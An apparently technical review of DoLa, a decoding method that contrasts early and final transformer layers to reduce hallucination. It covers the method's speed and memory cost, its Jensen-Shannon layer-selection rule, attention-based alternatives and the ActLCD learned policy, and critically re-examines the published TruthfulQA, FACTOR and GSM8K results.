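DoLa is no longer part of Hugging Face's main transformers library. The release notes, *transformers 4.56.0*, list it among the removed decoding strategies, and *Generation*, the documentation for a release candidate of version 5, omits the option. The code is now in a separate repository, `transformers-community/dola`. In Hugging Face's usage example, users set `custom_generate` to that repository's name and allow the library to run remote code.

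### Time and memory

The range also affects the cost, because the code applies the output matrix to every candidate layer at every token before it knows which one it will use. Chuang and colleagues measured the following times on NVIDIA V100 processors, with one prompt at a time and 50 new tokens per prompt:

| Model | Plain decoding (ms per token) | DoLa (ms per token) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
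| LLaMA-7B | 45.4 | 48.0 | 1.06 |
| LLaMA-13B | 77.3 | 83.1 | 1.08 |
| LLaMA-33B | 146.7 | 156.7 | 1.07 |
| LLaMA-65B | 321.6 | 324.9 | 1.01 |

The extra memory is also small. On LLaMA-7B, peak memory use rose by about 150 megabytes above the roughly 13 gigabytes needed for the model and plain decoding.

Sakai and colleagues found a larger slowdown on LLaMA-7B. Over 100 TruthfulQA questions, the average time rose from 0.84 to 1.03 seconds per question, which they report as a ratio of 1.24. Their study evaluates multiple-choice answers, so they probably timed the scoring of ready-made answers, whereas Chuang and colleagues timed generation. A model can process all the tokens of a ready-made answer in parallel, so a pass without DoLa takes little time per token, but DoLa still has to compare full distributions at every position. Differences in hardware and code could also explain some of the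 gap.

A rough calculation suggests that neither figure will apply to newer models. LLaMA-7B has hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000, so its output matrix has about 131 million entries. Applying it to eight extra layers takes about a billion multiplications per token, or 16 per cent of the number needed for the model's 6.7 billion weights. LLaMA-3.1-8B has hidden states of the same length but a vocabulary of about 128,000, so eight candidates add roughly half as many multiplications as the whole model needs. The measured slowdown could be smaller, since multiplications are only part of the running time, but a narrower range would reduce the extra work proportionally.

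## Picking one layer per token by Jensen-Shannon divergence

For each token, DoLa picks the candidate layer in the chosen range whose prediction differs most from the final layer's, as measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD).

### The rule and the reason for it

JSD builds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares a distribution p with a reference distribution m:

KL(p ‖ m) = Σ p(x) · ln( p(x) / m(x) )

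The sum covers every token x in the vocabulary. It is zero when p and m are identical and grows when p puts a lot of probability on tokens that are unlikely under m. Swapping p and m changes the result, and the result is infinite if p gives some probability to a token that has none under m. JSD removes both problems by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, m = (p + q)/2:

JSD(p, q) = ½ · KL(p ‖ m) + ½ · KL(q ‖ m)

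It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to ln 2 ≈ 0.693, for distributions with no token in common. (The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.) DoLa's rule is then

M = the candidate layer j with the largest JSD(q_N, q_j)

where q_N is the final layer's distribution and q_j is the early-exit distribution at layer j. One pass through the model supplies all the hidden states, so the rule can make a new choice at every token without running the model again.

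Chuang and colleagues reason that a large distance means the model changes its prediction a lot after that layer, so the later layers have probably added knowledge that the earlier ones lacked. In their example, LLaMA-7B answers a question about the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize. The early-exit distributions stay far from the final one even in the upper layers when the model predicts the name "Wole Soyinka" and the year "1986", but not when it predicts words like "was" and "the" or copies phrases from the question. Since the pattern varies from token to token, they argue that the early layer should vary too.

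DoLa also states that the method needs an early layer containing "plausible but less factual" information. The selection rule doesn't check for that, because it measures only how far a layer's predictions are from the final layer's. A large distance can mean that the predictions are plausible but wrong, or that they are useless.

### A worked example with three tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, B is the right answer, and three early layers are available:

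| | A | B | C | JSD from the final layer | Winner after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | – | – |
| Layer a | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.077 | B |
| Layer b | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.043 | A |
| Layer c | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.007 | B |

Plain greedy decoding picks A. With α = 0.1, the plausibility constraint sets the threshold at 0.05, so all three tokens remain candidates.

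If the range includes all three layers, the rule picks layer a. The contrast scores are ln(0.50/0.60) = −0.18 for A, ln(0.40/0.10) = 1.39 for B and ln(0.10/0.30) = −1.10 for C, so B scores highest and DoLa corrects the mistake.

If the range includes only b and c, the rule picks b. The scores are then 0.41 for A, 0.18 for B and −1.20 for C, so the model still answers A. Layer c would have given −0.10, 0.29 and −0.41, making the model answer B, which is correct. The rule doesn't pick c because its distribution is closer to the final layer's than b's is.

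B overtakes A exactly when the early layer favours A over B by a larger factor than the final layer does, which explains all three outcomes. The final layer favours A by a factor of 0.50/0.40 = 1.25, compared with 6 at layer a, 1.8 at layer c and 1 at layer b. JSD adds up differences over the whole vocabulary, including all the tokens that the plausibility constraint will discard, rather than measuring this factor.

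### Subtracting a uniform layer

Layer b doesn't just leave A in first place. It gives back the final layer's distribution unchanged. To see why, write out the softmax of the contrast scores. Since e raised to the power of ln(q_N/q_M) is simply q_N/q_M, the new probability of a plausible token x is

p̂(x) = [q_N(x) / q_M(x)] / Σ [q_N(v) / q_M(v)]

where the sum covers the plausible tokens v. If layer M is uniform over a vocabulary of V tokens, every q_M equals 1/V. The V's cancel and leave

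p̂(x) = q_N(x) / Σ q_N(v)

This is the final distribution, rescaled so that the plausible tokens add up to one. In the example every token is plausible, so the result is 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 again. Greedy search gives the same output as plain decoding, apart from any repetition penalty. Sampling changes only because the constraint removes the unlikely tokens.

The three-token example understates the problem, because a uniform distribution looks much more distant in a realistic vocabulary. Suppose A, B and C keep the same probabilities at the final layer and at layers a and c, but the vocabulary also has about 32,000 other tokens, as in LLaMA-7B, with almost no probability at those layers. A uniform layer now gives A, B and C about 0.00003 each and spreads nearly all its probability over the other tokens. Its JSD from the final layer rises from 0.043 to about 0.69, almost the maximum, while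 layer a's stays at 0.077. With all three layers available, the rule would now pick the uniform layer, and the contrast would have no effect.

Real early exits are never exactly uniform, although *PruneCD* finds that those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct come close. Contrasting with a nearly uniform layer can reverse the order of two tokens only if their final-layer probabilities are already close. For example, if the early layer gives every plausible token between half and twice the uniform probability, its probabilities for any two of them differ by at most a factor of four, so the contrast can reverse their order only if their final-layer probabilities are also within a factor of four of each other.

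### A different formula in the library code

The Hugging Face code for DoLa reverses the KL terms in JSD. It computes KL(m ‖ p), the divergence from the average to each layer's distribution, instead of KL(p ‖ m). The result is still zero for identical distributions, but it has no upper limit and gives much more weight to tokens with almost no probability in one of the two layers.

In the worked example, the library's formula gives a, b and c values of 0.087, 0.047 and 0.007, so the picks stay the same. But the two formulas can disagree. If a layer d gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.700, 0.299 and 0.001, its true JSD would be 0.044, below layer a's 0.077, so the published rule would still pick a and answer B. The library's formula would give d a value of 0.094, above a's 0.087, so it would pick d. The answer would then be C, because its probability grows a hundredfold from d to the final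 layer. Finding out how often the formulas disagree on real text would require running both.

The same code averages the distances over all the prompts in a batch and picks one layer for the whole batch at each step, so the answer to one prompt can depend on the other prompts in the batch. Running one prompt at a time avoids this and gives true per-token selection.

### What the rule selects in practice

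The best evidence that the farthest layer varies from token to token comes from the CoNLL-2003 experiment, in which Chuang and colleagues let LLaMA-7B search every even-numbered layer:

| Farthest layer | Tokens in names | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.56% | 75.55% |
| 2 to 20 | 6.82% | 2.84% |
| 22 to 28 | 32.21% | 8.66% |
| 30 | 25.40% | 12.98% |

The farthest layer is usually at the start or end of the network. Layer 0 is picked for a large share of the other tokens, but for many ordinary words the choice of early layer has no effect, because the plausibility constraint leaves only one candidate token.

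However, DoLa never searches the whole network in its main experiments, and restricting the range removes most of the variation. In the bottom range, the rule must pick layer 0 at least as often as in the full search, since a layer that is farthest among all candidates is also farthest among any subset that includes it. In the top range, which DoLa uses for LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, Sakai and colleagues found that the rule picked layer 16, the shallowest layer allowed, in over 80 per cent of cases. In the full search on CoNLL-2003, layer 16 was the farthest for only 0.16 per cent of ordinary tokens and for none of the tokens in names. The datasets differ, but the rule most likely picks layer 16 so often on TruthfulQA because the range starts there.

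Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows even less variation. On multiple-choice TruthfulQA, *PruneCD* reports that the rule always selected layer 16 when it searched the upper half and layer 0 when it searched the lower half. In one answer, about why matadors wave red capes, layer 16 had the largest divergence for every token, whether or not the token carried factual content.

The shallow end wins in these models because the distance to the final layer mostly shrinks with depth. In a different kind of model the deep end can win instead. Sun, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models*, adapted DoLa to FLAN-T5, an encoder-decoder model, in which one stack of layers reads the prompt and a second stack writes the answer. In their example, from a version with 24 decoder layers, the JSD climbs from 0.0016 at layer 2 to 0.0266 at layer 22, so the rule picks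 the deepest candidate. They attribute the late shifts to the decoder, which consults the encoder's reading of the prompt again at every layer. The contrast worked well in this case. It moved "lacking", a word that the prompt required, from fifth place to first. (Their version keeps the final logits and adds a multiple of the difference, so it isn't quite DoLa's formula.)

In both cases the selected layer is at the edge of the range, so choosing the range nearly determines the layer. If a search over layers 16 to 30 selects layer 16 four times out of five, the method is mostly a fixed contrast with layer 16.

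Chuang and colleagues want the rule to contrast the layers before and after a sudden change in the prediction, but the farthest layer may not be near that change. If the distances at layers 16, 20, 24 and 28 are 0.68, 0.66, 0.65 and 0.10, the prediction changes sharply after layer 24, but the rule picks layer 16. Choosing the layer just before the largest drop between neighbouring candidates would give layer 24.

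Choosing too early a layer can make the contrast less informative. Da Silva and colleagues plotted the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers on TruthfulQA, and both stayed low until they rose at the same layer. Contrasting with a layer well before that point can therefore do little to separate them. On non-English tasks, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Multilingual Contrastive Decoding via Language-Agnostic Layers Skipping* that the early exits are in a different language from the final output until the last few layers. The divergence is then large because the languages differ, regardless of factual content.

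### Fixing one layer for the whole task

If the rule nearly always picks the same layer, a well-chosen fixed layer might do as well. Chuang and colleagues tested this with a variant called DoLa-static, which tries each layer on validation data and keeps the best one for the whole task. The next table compares it with their other variants on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. The DoLa scores all come from the version without the final softmax, so answer length may have inflated them.

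| MC1 / MC2 / MC3 | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-33B | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 25.6 / 40.6 / 19.2 | 28.3 / 43.3 / 20.8 | 31.7 / 49.5 / 24.2 | 30.8 / 46.9 / 22.7 |
| Layer 0 only | 31.6 / 61.7 / 30.1 | 28.5 / 62.3 / 30.2 | 31.4 / 61.1 / 31.1 | 31.0 / 63.6 / 31.2 |
| Per token, all even layers | 32.0 / 63.9 / 31.2 | 30.5 / 62.3 / 31.0 | 29.1 / 61.5 / 30.7 | 30.5 / 62.0 / 31.7 |
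| Per token, top range (DoLa) | 32.2 / 63.8 / 32.1 | 28.9 / 64.9 / 34.8 | 30.5 / 62.3 / 34.0 | 31.1 / 64.6 / 34.3 |
| Best fixed layer | 34.5 / 68.3 / 40.0 | 33.0 / 66.9 / 38.4 | 27.9 / 61.9 / 33.7 | 29.3 / 63.7 / 35.7 |

On the two smaller models, the fixed layer scores higher than the per-token rule on all three measures, with a gap of nearly 8 points on MC3 for LLaMA-7B. The per-token rule scores higher on all three measures for the 33B model and on two of them for the 65B model.

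The LLaMA-7B result fits poorly with the idea that the best layer to subtract is the one most different from the final layer. Layer 30, the deepest candidate in the range, did best in validation, but the rule picks layer 16, the shallowest, for most tokens. LLaMA-13B also did best with its deepest candidate.

The other benchmarks don't have the softmax problem. Each cell below gives the accuracy of the plain model, the best fixed layer and the per-token rule, in that order.

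| Plain / fixed / per token | FACTOR News | FACTOR Wiki | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 58.3 / 62.5 / 62.0 | 58.6 / 62.7 / 62.2 | 60.1 / 62.8 / 64.1 | 10.8 / 10.2 / 10.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | 61.1 / 63.6 / 62.5 | 62.6 / 65.8 / 66.2 | 66.6 / 67.4 / 67.6 | 16.7 / 19.5 / 18.0 |
| LLaMA-33B | 63.8 / 66.2 / 65.4 | 69.5 / 71.3 / 70.3 | 69.9 / 70.2 / 72.1 | 33.8 / 33.7 / 35.5 |
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 / 67.5 / 66.2 | 72.2 / 73.5 / 72.4 | 70.5 / 72.1 / 72.9 | 51.2 / 51.8 / 54.0 |

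The fixed layer scores higher than the per-token rule in seven of the eight comparisons on FACTOR, while the per-token rule scores higher in seven of the eight on the reasoning tasks. Chuang and colleagues write that the rule consistently does better on reasoning, but the fixed layer is 1.5 points ahead for LLaMA-13B on GSM8K.

Most of these margins are small. The News set has 1,036 items, so the fixed layer's lead there is 5 to 13 items per model. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, and the rule's largest lead, 2.2 points on the 65B model, is about 29 problems. The same approach leads consistently enough within each group that the differences probably aren't all noise, but neither is clearly better overall.

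How each fixed layer was chosen may explain the split. For FACTOR, the validation data came from the same benchmark. For both reasoning tasks, Chuang and colleagues chose the fixed layer on a sample of GSM8K questions, so it was not tuned for StrategyQA. On StrategyQA, the per-token rule beat the fixed layer with all four models, by 0.2 to 1.9 points. The rule's range of candidate layers was chosen on the same GSM8K sample, but a range is a coarser choice than a single layer and is less likely to overfit the sample.

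### The case for choosing per token

Chuang and colleagues prefer the per-token rule, even though it often scores slightly lower, partly because the best fixed layer changes with the sample of questions. They drew two separate samples, each a tenth of the GSM8K training questions, and tried every fixed layer of LLaMA-7B on both. Layer 10 was best on one sample and layer 2 on the other, and using layer 10 on the second sample lowered accuracy. When it searched the bottom range of layers, the per-token rule came close to the best fixed layer on both samples.

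This is a weak test of a reasonable argument. LLaMA-7B solves only about one GSM8K problem in ten, so a few lucky answers can decide which layer scores highest. It is also the only model in the family that DoLa doesn't help on GSM8K, scoring 10.8 per cent on the test set without DoLa and 10.5 with the per-token rule. Stability matters more where DoLa improves the score. The StrategyQA results are better evidence for the same point.

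DoLa also justifies choosing a layer per token by noting that ranges need far fewer validation runs than single layers. This saving comes from testing fewer options, which doesn't require the per-token rule. A user could test only the shallowest layer of each range (layers 0 and 16 for LLaMA-7B). This would also take two runs, and it would save work at every token afterwards.

### Layer 0, all layers and random layers

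In the TruthfulQA table, comparing the row for layer 0 with the row for all even layers nearly isolates the effect of choosing a layer for each token. The all-even-layers variant can also subtract layer 0, so the two differ only at tokens where another layer has a higher Jensen-Shannon divergence from the final layer. Judging by CoNLL-2003, those tokens should mostly be names, where choosing the right layer ought to help most.

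Picking the layer per token by Jensen-Shannon divergence makes almost no difference compared with always using layer 0. Averaged over the four models, it lowers MC1 by 0.1 points and raises MC2 by 0.25 and MC3 by 0.5. Moving the search to the top range adds another 2.7 points to MC3 on average, so on this benchmark the range matters more than choosing a layer per token within it.

The bias towards long answers could explain much of layer 0's apparent success. If layer 0 is close to uniform, subtracting it without a final softmax adds about ln(32,000) ≈ 10.4 to the log-probability of every plausible token.

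Chuang and colleagues also tested random layers on FACTOR, to check whether the rule itself does anything. The table gives the change in accuracy from the plain model, in percentage points:

| | News, random layer | News, per-token rule | Wiki, random layer | Wiki, per-token rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | +1.7 | +3.7 | +1.0 | +3.6 |
| LLaMA-13B | −7.3 | +1.4 | −7.8 | +3.6 |
| LLaMA-33B | −2.4 | +1.6 | −3.4 | +0.8 |
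| LLaMA-65B | −1.5 | +2.6 | −5.0 | +0.2 |

The DoLa paper concludes that random selection is worse than plain decoding and that the JSD rule is therefore essential. Random selection is worse for the three larger models, by 1.5 to 7.8 points, but the claim is wrong for LLaMA-7B, where random selection beats plain decoding by 1.7 points on News and 1.0 on Wiki. The JSD rule beats random selection for all four models on both datasets, by 2.0 to 11.4 points.

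This shows that a careless choice of layer can seriously hurt performance, but not that the layer has to change from token to token. A fixed layer also beats random selection on every model, and it usually beats the Jensen-Shannon rule as well.

Random selection may also score lower for a reason unrelated to which layers are good. The four completions in a FACTOR item share many words. With a fixed layer or the JSD rule, the words before two completions diverge get identical scores in both, so they can't affect the comparison. If the random version draws a new layer for every token of every completion, those shared words get different scores by chance, and the noise can decide which completion scores highest. A fairer control would draw one random layer per item and use it for all four completions.

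The most useful missing comparison is between the per-token rule and always using the shallowest layer of the same range, on tasks where the model writes its own answers. If they score the same, the rule only adds computation. Results so far make this the likelier outcome for LLaMA-7B in the top range and for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in either half, since the rule rarely picks any other layer there. It is less certain for reasoning tasks, where the rule did beat the validated fixed layers. Chuang's original code can run both versions by changing one option. The list "16,32" fixes layer 16 as the early layer of a 32-layer model, and any list of more than two layers turns on the per-token rule.

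## Other signals for picking the layer and deciding when to contrast

DoLa picks its early layer by comparing next-token predictions, and it applies the contrast at every token. Two later methods still subtract a single early layer, but each changes one of these steps. Sakai and colleagues pick the layer from the model's attention instead of its predictions. Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding (ActLCD) trains a small network to decide at each token whether to contrast.

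### Three rules based on attention

A transformer layer updates the current token's vector partly by drawing information from earlier tokens. It does so through several attention heads, and each head spreads a total weight of one over the tokens so far. Sakai and colleagues average the weights of all the heads in a layer, which gives one attention distribution per layer. They test three ways of picking a candidate layer from these distributions:

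- **Attention JSD** picks the layer whose attention distribution has the largest Jensen-Shannon divergence from the final layer's.
- **Highest entropy** picks the layer that spreads its attention most widely.
- **Lowest entropy** picks the layer that concentrates its attention most.

If a(i) is the attention weight on token i, the entropy is −Σ a(i) · ln a(i). A layer that divides its attention equally among four tokens has an entropy of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If it puts 97 per cent on one token and 1 per cent on each of the other three, the entropy is about 0.17.

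The argument for attention JSD is that a layer that attends to different tokens than the final layer does may be at a different stage of the computation. Low attention entropy may mean that the layer relies on a few specific pieces of evidence. The argument for high entropy is weaker, since it is only a hypothesis that broad attention could also be a useful cue.

Once a rule has picked a layer, decoding continues as in DoLa. Attention weights don't show whether that layer's early-exit distribution gives high probability to a plausible wrong answer or is nearly uniform.

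The entropy rules are slightly faster than DoLa because they need an early exit only at the layer they pick. On LLaMA-7B, scoring a TruthfulQA question with them took 1.15 to 1.20 times as long as with the plain model, compared with 1.24 times for DoLa and 1.27 for attention JSD. The speed advantage should be larger in models with bigger vocabularies. However, fast attention routines like FlashAttention avoid storing the attention weights, so reading them may slow down other steps.

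### TruthfulQA results on ten models

Each cell lists results for the plain model, DoLa, attention JSD, highest entropy and lowest entropy, in that order. Sakai and colleagues ran the 33B and 65B models with weights rounded to 8 bits.

| Plain / DoLa / JSD / highest / lowest | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.3 / 34.6 / 34.1 / 34.0 / 33.4 | 40.4 / 56.5 / 56.2 / 55.4 / 62.8 | 20.6 / 30.5 / 29.3 / 28.8 / 36.5 |
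| LLaMA-13B | 28.3 / 30.5 / 32.2 / 32.1 / 30.2 | 42.7 / 59.0 / 61.5 / 60.4 / 60.7 | 22.4 / 32.9 / 36.0 / 35.4 / 34.2 |
| LLaMA-33B | 30.4 / 32.0 / 30.8 / 29.0 / 30.4 | 47.1 / 57.7 / 57.5 / 57.8 / 57.6 | 24.6 / 33.0 / 33.1 / 33.3 / 32.8 |
| LLaMA-65B | 30.8 / 33.3 / 32.3 / 31.0 / 32.4 | 46.5 / 58.7 / 59.0 / 59.7 / 59.2 | 24.8 / 32.7 / 33.8 / 34.6 / 33.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 31.5 / 36.8 / 36.8 / 36.5 / 37.2 | 47.5 / 57.7 / 57.7 / 57.6 / 58.2 | 24.6 / 31.1 / 31.2 / 30.9 / 31.1 |
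| Mistral-7B | 30.8 / 35.1 / 35.0 / 35.0 / 35.0 | 48.0 / 56.3 / 56.4 / 56.3 / 56.3 | 25.6 / 29.9 / 30.1 / 29.9 / 29.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 31.6 / 35.6 / 35.6 / 35.5 / 35.5 | 49.1 / 57.4 / 57.5 / 57.4 / 57.4 | 26.3 / 30.6 / 30.6 / 30.6 / 30.5 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 27.5 / 34.3 / 33.8 / 34.2 / 34.0 | 44.5 / 55.9 / 55.9 / 55.9 / 56.0 | 23.9 / 29.7 / 29.5 / 29.6 / 29.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 27.1 / 34.3 / 30.8 / 30.0 / 28.3 | 42.6 / 3.0 / 46.9 / 54.3 / 53.3 | 22.0 / 31.1 / 27.8 / 28.0 / 30.8 |
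| Phi-2 | 28.5 / 33.4 / 35.0 / 33.4 / 29.3 | 42.8 / 55.5 / 55.1 / 53.3 / 59.5 | 21.9 / 30.3 / 28.2 / 28.7 / 34.8 |

(The MC2 of 3.0 for DoLa on Gemma-2-2B is almost certainly an error. An MC3 of 31.1 means that a true answer ranked first on at least 31 per cent of questions. For MC2 to be as low as 3.0, those questions would need more than nine false answers each on average.)

The averages over the ten models don't support Sakai and colleagues' conclusion that their rules, especially attention JSD and lowest entropy, consistently outperform DoLa. DoLa has the highest average MC1, at 34.0, followed by attention JSD at 33.6, highest entropy at 33.1 and lowest entropy at 32.6. On MC3, lowest entropy leads with 32.4, while DoLa scores 31.2 and the other two rules 31.0 each. On LLaMA-33B, the highest-entropy rule scores below the plain model on MC1.

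The best attention rule beats DoLa's MC3 score by more than 0.3 points on only four models, and the best rule differs among them. It is lowest entropy on LLaMA-7B and Phi-2, attention JSD on LLaMA-13B, and highest entropy on LLaMA-65B. A user would have to choose the rule by validation.

On Mistral-7B, picking the layer with the highest attention entropy and picking the one with the lowest, from the same range, gave identical scores on all three measures. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, the scores differed by at most 0.1 points. If attention entropy identified useful layers, one rule should do clearly better than the other. The choice of layer seems to make almost no difference in these two models, which fits the earlier suspicion that their early exits are nearly flat.

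On LLaMA-7B, however, the lowest-entropy rule beats the highest-entropy rule by 7.7 points on MC3. The lowest-entropy rule spread its choices over layers 22 to 30, whereas attention JSD, like DoLa, mostly chose layer 16. But always using layer 30 also beat DoLa's rule on this model, so the lowest-entropy rule may score well because it picks deeper layers. Comparing it with a fixed layer from the same part of the network would show whether using attention helps. The length bias in multiple-choice scoring may also contribute to the gain, particularly since MC1 falls.

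### FACTOR results

Each cell gives accuracy on the Wiki and News sets.

| Model | Plain | DoLa | Attention JSD | Highest entropy | Lowest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 58.3 / 58.2 | 62.1 / 61.7 | 62.4 / 61.5 | 62.6 / 62.0 | 62.0 / 62.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | 62.5 / 60.7 | 66.2 / 62.5 | 66.3 / 62.7 | 66.5 / 63.4 | 66.2 / 63.0 |
| LLaMA-33B | 68.3 / 62.5 | 69.0 / 63.5 | 68.6 / 65.3 | 69.0 / 65.2 | 68.8 / 65.5 |
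| LLaMA-65B | 72.1 / 62.8 | 70.4 / 63.5 | 70.9 / 65.2 | 70.8 / 65.3 | 71.1 / 65.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 60.5 / 74.0 | 63.3 / 74.8 | 64.1 / 73.3 | 63.3 / 73.6 | 63.2 / 72.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.6 / 75.9 | 64.6 / 75.9 | 64.5 / 75.3 | 64.4 / 76.3 | 64.4 / 76.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 63.9 / 75.6 | 67.4 / 75.9 | 67.4 / 74.6 | 67.3 / 74.8 | 67.1 / 74.6 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 56.5 / 68.9 | 61.6 / 69.4 | 61.0 / 69.5 | 61.5 / 69.4 | 60.9 / 69.5 |
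| Gemma-2-2B | 52.4 / 67.7 | 40.4 / 46.5 | 40.0 / 44.0 | 40.0 / 45.2 | 45.3 / 52.7 |
| Phi-2 | 54.6 / 57.8 | 58.5 / 61.7 | 58.8 / 61.4 | 58.6 / 60.3 | 55.1 / 58.6 |

Most differences between DoLa and the attention rules are under one point, and changing the signal doesn't fix layer contrast on the models where it fails. Every contrastive method lowers LLaMA-65B's accuracy on the Wiki set by 1.0 to 1.7 points, and Gemma-2-2B loses 7 to 24 points. On Gemma-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, all three attention rules score below the plain model on News, while DoLa scores slightly above it.

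On the News set, the attention rules clearly beat DoLa with LLaMA-33B and LLaMA-65B, by 1.7 to 2.0 points, or about 18 to 21 of the 1,036 items. Layer 0 has no attention weights, so the attention rules start at layer 2, while DoLa's range on these models starts at layer 0, which its rule tends to favour. All three attention rules score within 0.3 points of each other here, so the most likely explanation is that leaving out layer 0 helped, and attention may have played no part. Running DoLa's own rule from layer 2 would test this.

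### Sharp and flat scores

Sakai and colleagues argue that flatter scores suit MC2 and MC3. They base this on two statistics for LLaMA-33B, the gap between the best true answer and the best false one and the standard deviation among the true answers.

| Method | Gap | Standard deviation | Gap ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoLa | 14.8 | 31.3 | 0.47 |
| Attention JSD | 10.3 | 23.6 | 0.44 |
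| Highest entropy | 8.5 | 17.5 | 0.49 |
| Lowest entropy | 10.2 | 23.1 | 0.44 |

They call DoLa's scores "sharp" and argue that this makes DoLa better at finding the single best answer, which MC1 rewards. But halving all of DoLa's scores would halve both statistics and leave MC1 and MC3 unchanged. The last column divides the gaps by the spread, and the ratios are about the same. On this evidence, the attention rules' scores could mostly be scaled-down versions of DoLa's.

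Flatter scores can affect MC2, but they hardly do when the gap is around 8.5, because the best true answer is then about 5,000 times as probable as the best false one. On this model, the highest-entropy rule leads DoLa by only 0.1 points on MC2 and 0.3 on MC3.

The MC1 comparison is more informative. DoLa and the highest-entropy rule both answered 150 of the 817 questions correctly. DoLa alone got another 111 right, and the highest-entropy rule alone got 87. The two methods clearly favour different answers, but a difference of 24 across the 198 questions that only one method got right could easily be chance, since coin flips would typically produce a difference of about 14.

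### A single attention head

Averaging the heads might hide a useful signal in one of them. Sakai and colleagues found that heads 6, 24 and 26 of LLaMA-7B agreed least with the average when choosing layers by the lowest-entropy rule. Head 6 alone scored 35.3, 64.9 and 38.4 on MC1, MC2 and MC3, compared with 32.4, 62.7 and 36.8 for the average of all 32 heads.

They then tested every head on five random sets of 100 TruthfulQA questions. Head 6 had the best MC3 on three sets and the second best on another, but missed the top three on the fifth. These sets come from the same 817 questions as the headline result, so they can't show that head 6 would help on new ones. Choosing a head on half the questions and testing it on the other half, as DoLa does when selecting its range, would have been a better check. The margin is also modest, given that the all-heads rule scores 33.4 on MC1 in the main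 results and 32.4 here under apparently identical settings.

A more basic reason to doubt head 6 is that the numbering of heads is arbitrary. The rule compares head 6 in one layer with head 6 in another, but swapping two heads within a layer, together with their weights, leaves the model's output unchanged, so head 6 in layer 22 has no built-in connection to head 6 in layer 24. The result may be real for this particular set of heads, but the number would mean nothing in another model.

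### Learning when to contrast

*Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025; not the SLED team) addresses a different problem with DoLa. Contrasting at every token can disturb easy predictions, and a model that has written one wrong token tends to build on it. In one of the paper's GSM8K examples, a man has 4 toys for 4 dogs, and then more dogs arrive. DoLa begins by calculating that he needs 4 more toys, when the model only had to restate the question. This mistake leads to a final answer of 29 instead of 33.

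ActLCD therefore makes a yes-or-no decision before each token. If the answer is yes, it uses DoLa's contrast, and if not, it uses the final layer as usual. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a reinforcement learning problem, in which a policy learns to choose actions that earn a high total reward:

- The **state** consists of hidden states and logits from the model's layers at the current token.
- The **action** is 1 to contrast or 0 to leave the prediction alone.
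- The **reward** is +1 for contrasting where the training label calls for it and +2 for correctly holding back. An unnecessary contrast costs 1 point and a missed one costs 5.

These rewards make the policy quick to contrast. Suppose it puts the chance that a token needs contrasting at p. Ignoring later tokens, the expected rewards are

contrast: p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−1) = 2p − 1

hold back: p · (−5) + (1 − p) · 2 = 2 − 7p

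Contrasting has a higher expected reward whenever p is above one third. With equal rewards and penalties, the threshold would be one half. Zhang and colleagues report that, compared with a default reward, their settings raised recall (the share of needed contrasts that the policy made) from 61 to 91 per cent and precision (the share of its contrasts that were needed) from 69 to 71 per cent.

The labels come from GPT-4o. The language model answers questions while a program logs its five most probable tokens at selected layers. GPT-4o then compares each answer with a reference and marks the false parts, and a matching program turns these marks into labels for individual tokens.

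During training, one network first learns to imitate the labels. A second network then learns to estimate the total future reward of each action, considering only actions to which the first network gives enough probability. Without this restriction, the policy could overrate actions that are rare in the data, because it learns from stored text and can't test them.

The labels record where the model made a mistake, not where DoLa's contrast would have corrected it, and this training can't fix that. The stored text also continues in the same way whichever action the policy considers, so the policy can't learn from it how contrasting now would change the rest of the answer. That limits the claim that ActLCD optimises whole sequences. A more direct way to label a token would be to generate the answer with and without the contrast at that token and check which version is right.

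The paper also defines its labels inconsistently. The text labels hallucinated tokens 1, but the pseudocode starts every token at 1 and changes the hallucinated ones to 0. Taken literally, the pseudocode would train the policy to contrast where the model was already right. Anyone reimplementing ActLCD needs to resolve this first.

### How ActLCD compares with DoLa and SLED

Zhang and colleagues tested five general-purpose models with roughly 7 to 16 billion parameters on TruthfulQA, StrategyQA, GSM8K and LongFact, which asks for long factual answers. The TruthfulQA column shows the percentage of truthful answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. LongFact's F1 score combines the share of stated facts that are true with the number of true facts, so longer answers can score higher. Each cell lists the scores for the plain model, DoLa, SLED and ActLCD,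 in that order.

| Plain / DoLa / SLED / ActLCD | TruthfulQA | LongFact | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 / 40.8 / 27.5 / 44.7 | 88.4 / 84.4 / 81.5 / 91.7 | 67.8 / 69.2 / 67.4 / 75.3 | 56.0 / 56.2 / 56.7 / 63.2 |
| GLM-4-9B | 56.1 / 48.4 / 41.9 / 57.4 | 89.6 / 90.3 / 86.2 / 88.2 | 69.6 / 67.4 / 70.5 / 72.6 | 60.1 / 57.0 / 61.0 / 64.1 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 37.9 / 51.8 / 38.0 / 57.7 | 81.3 / 80.0 / 81.5 / 81.5 | 73.5 / 71.0 / 73.4 / 73.8 | 53.2 / 51.1 / 53.5 / 59.0 |
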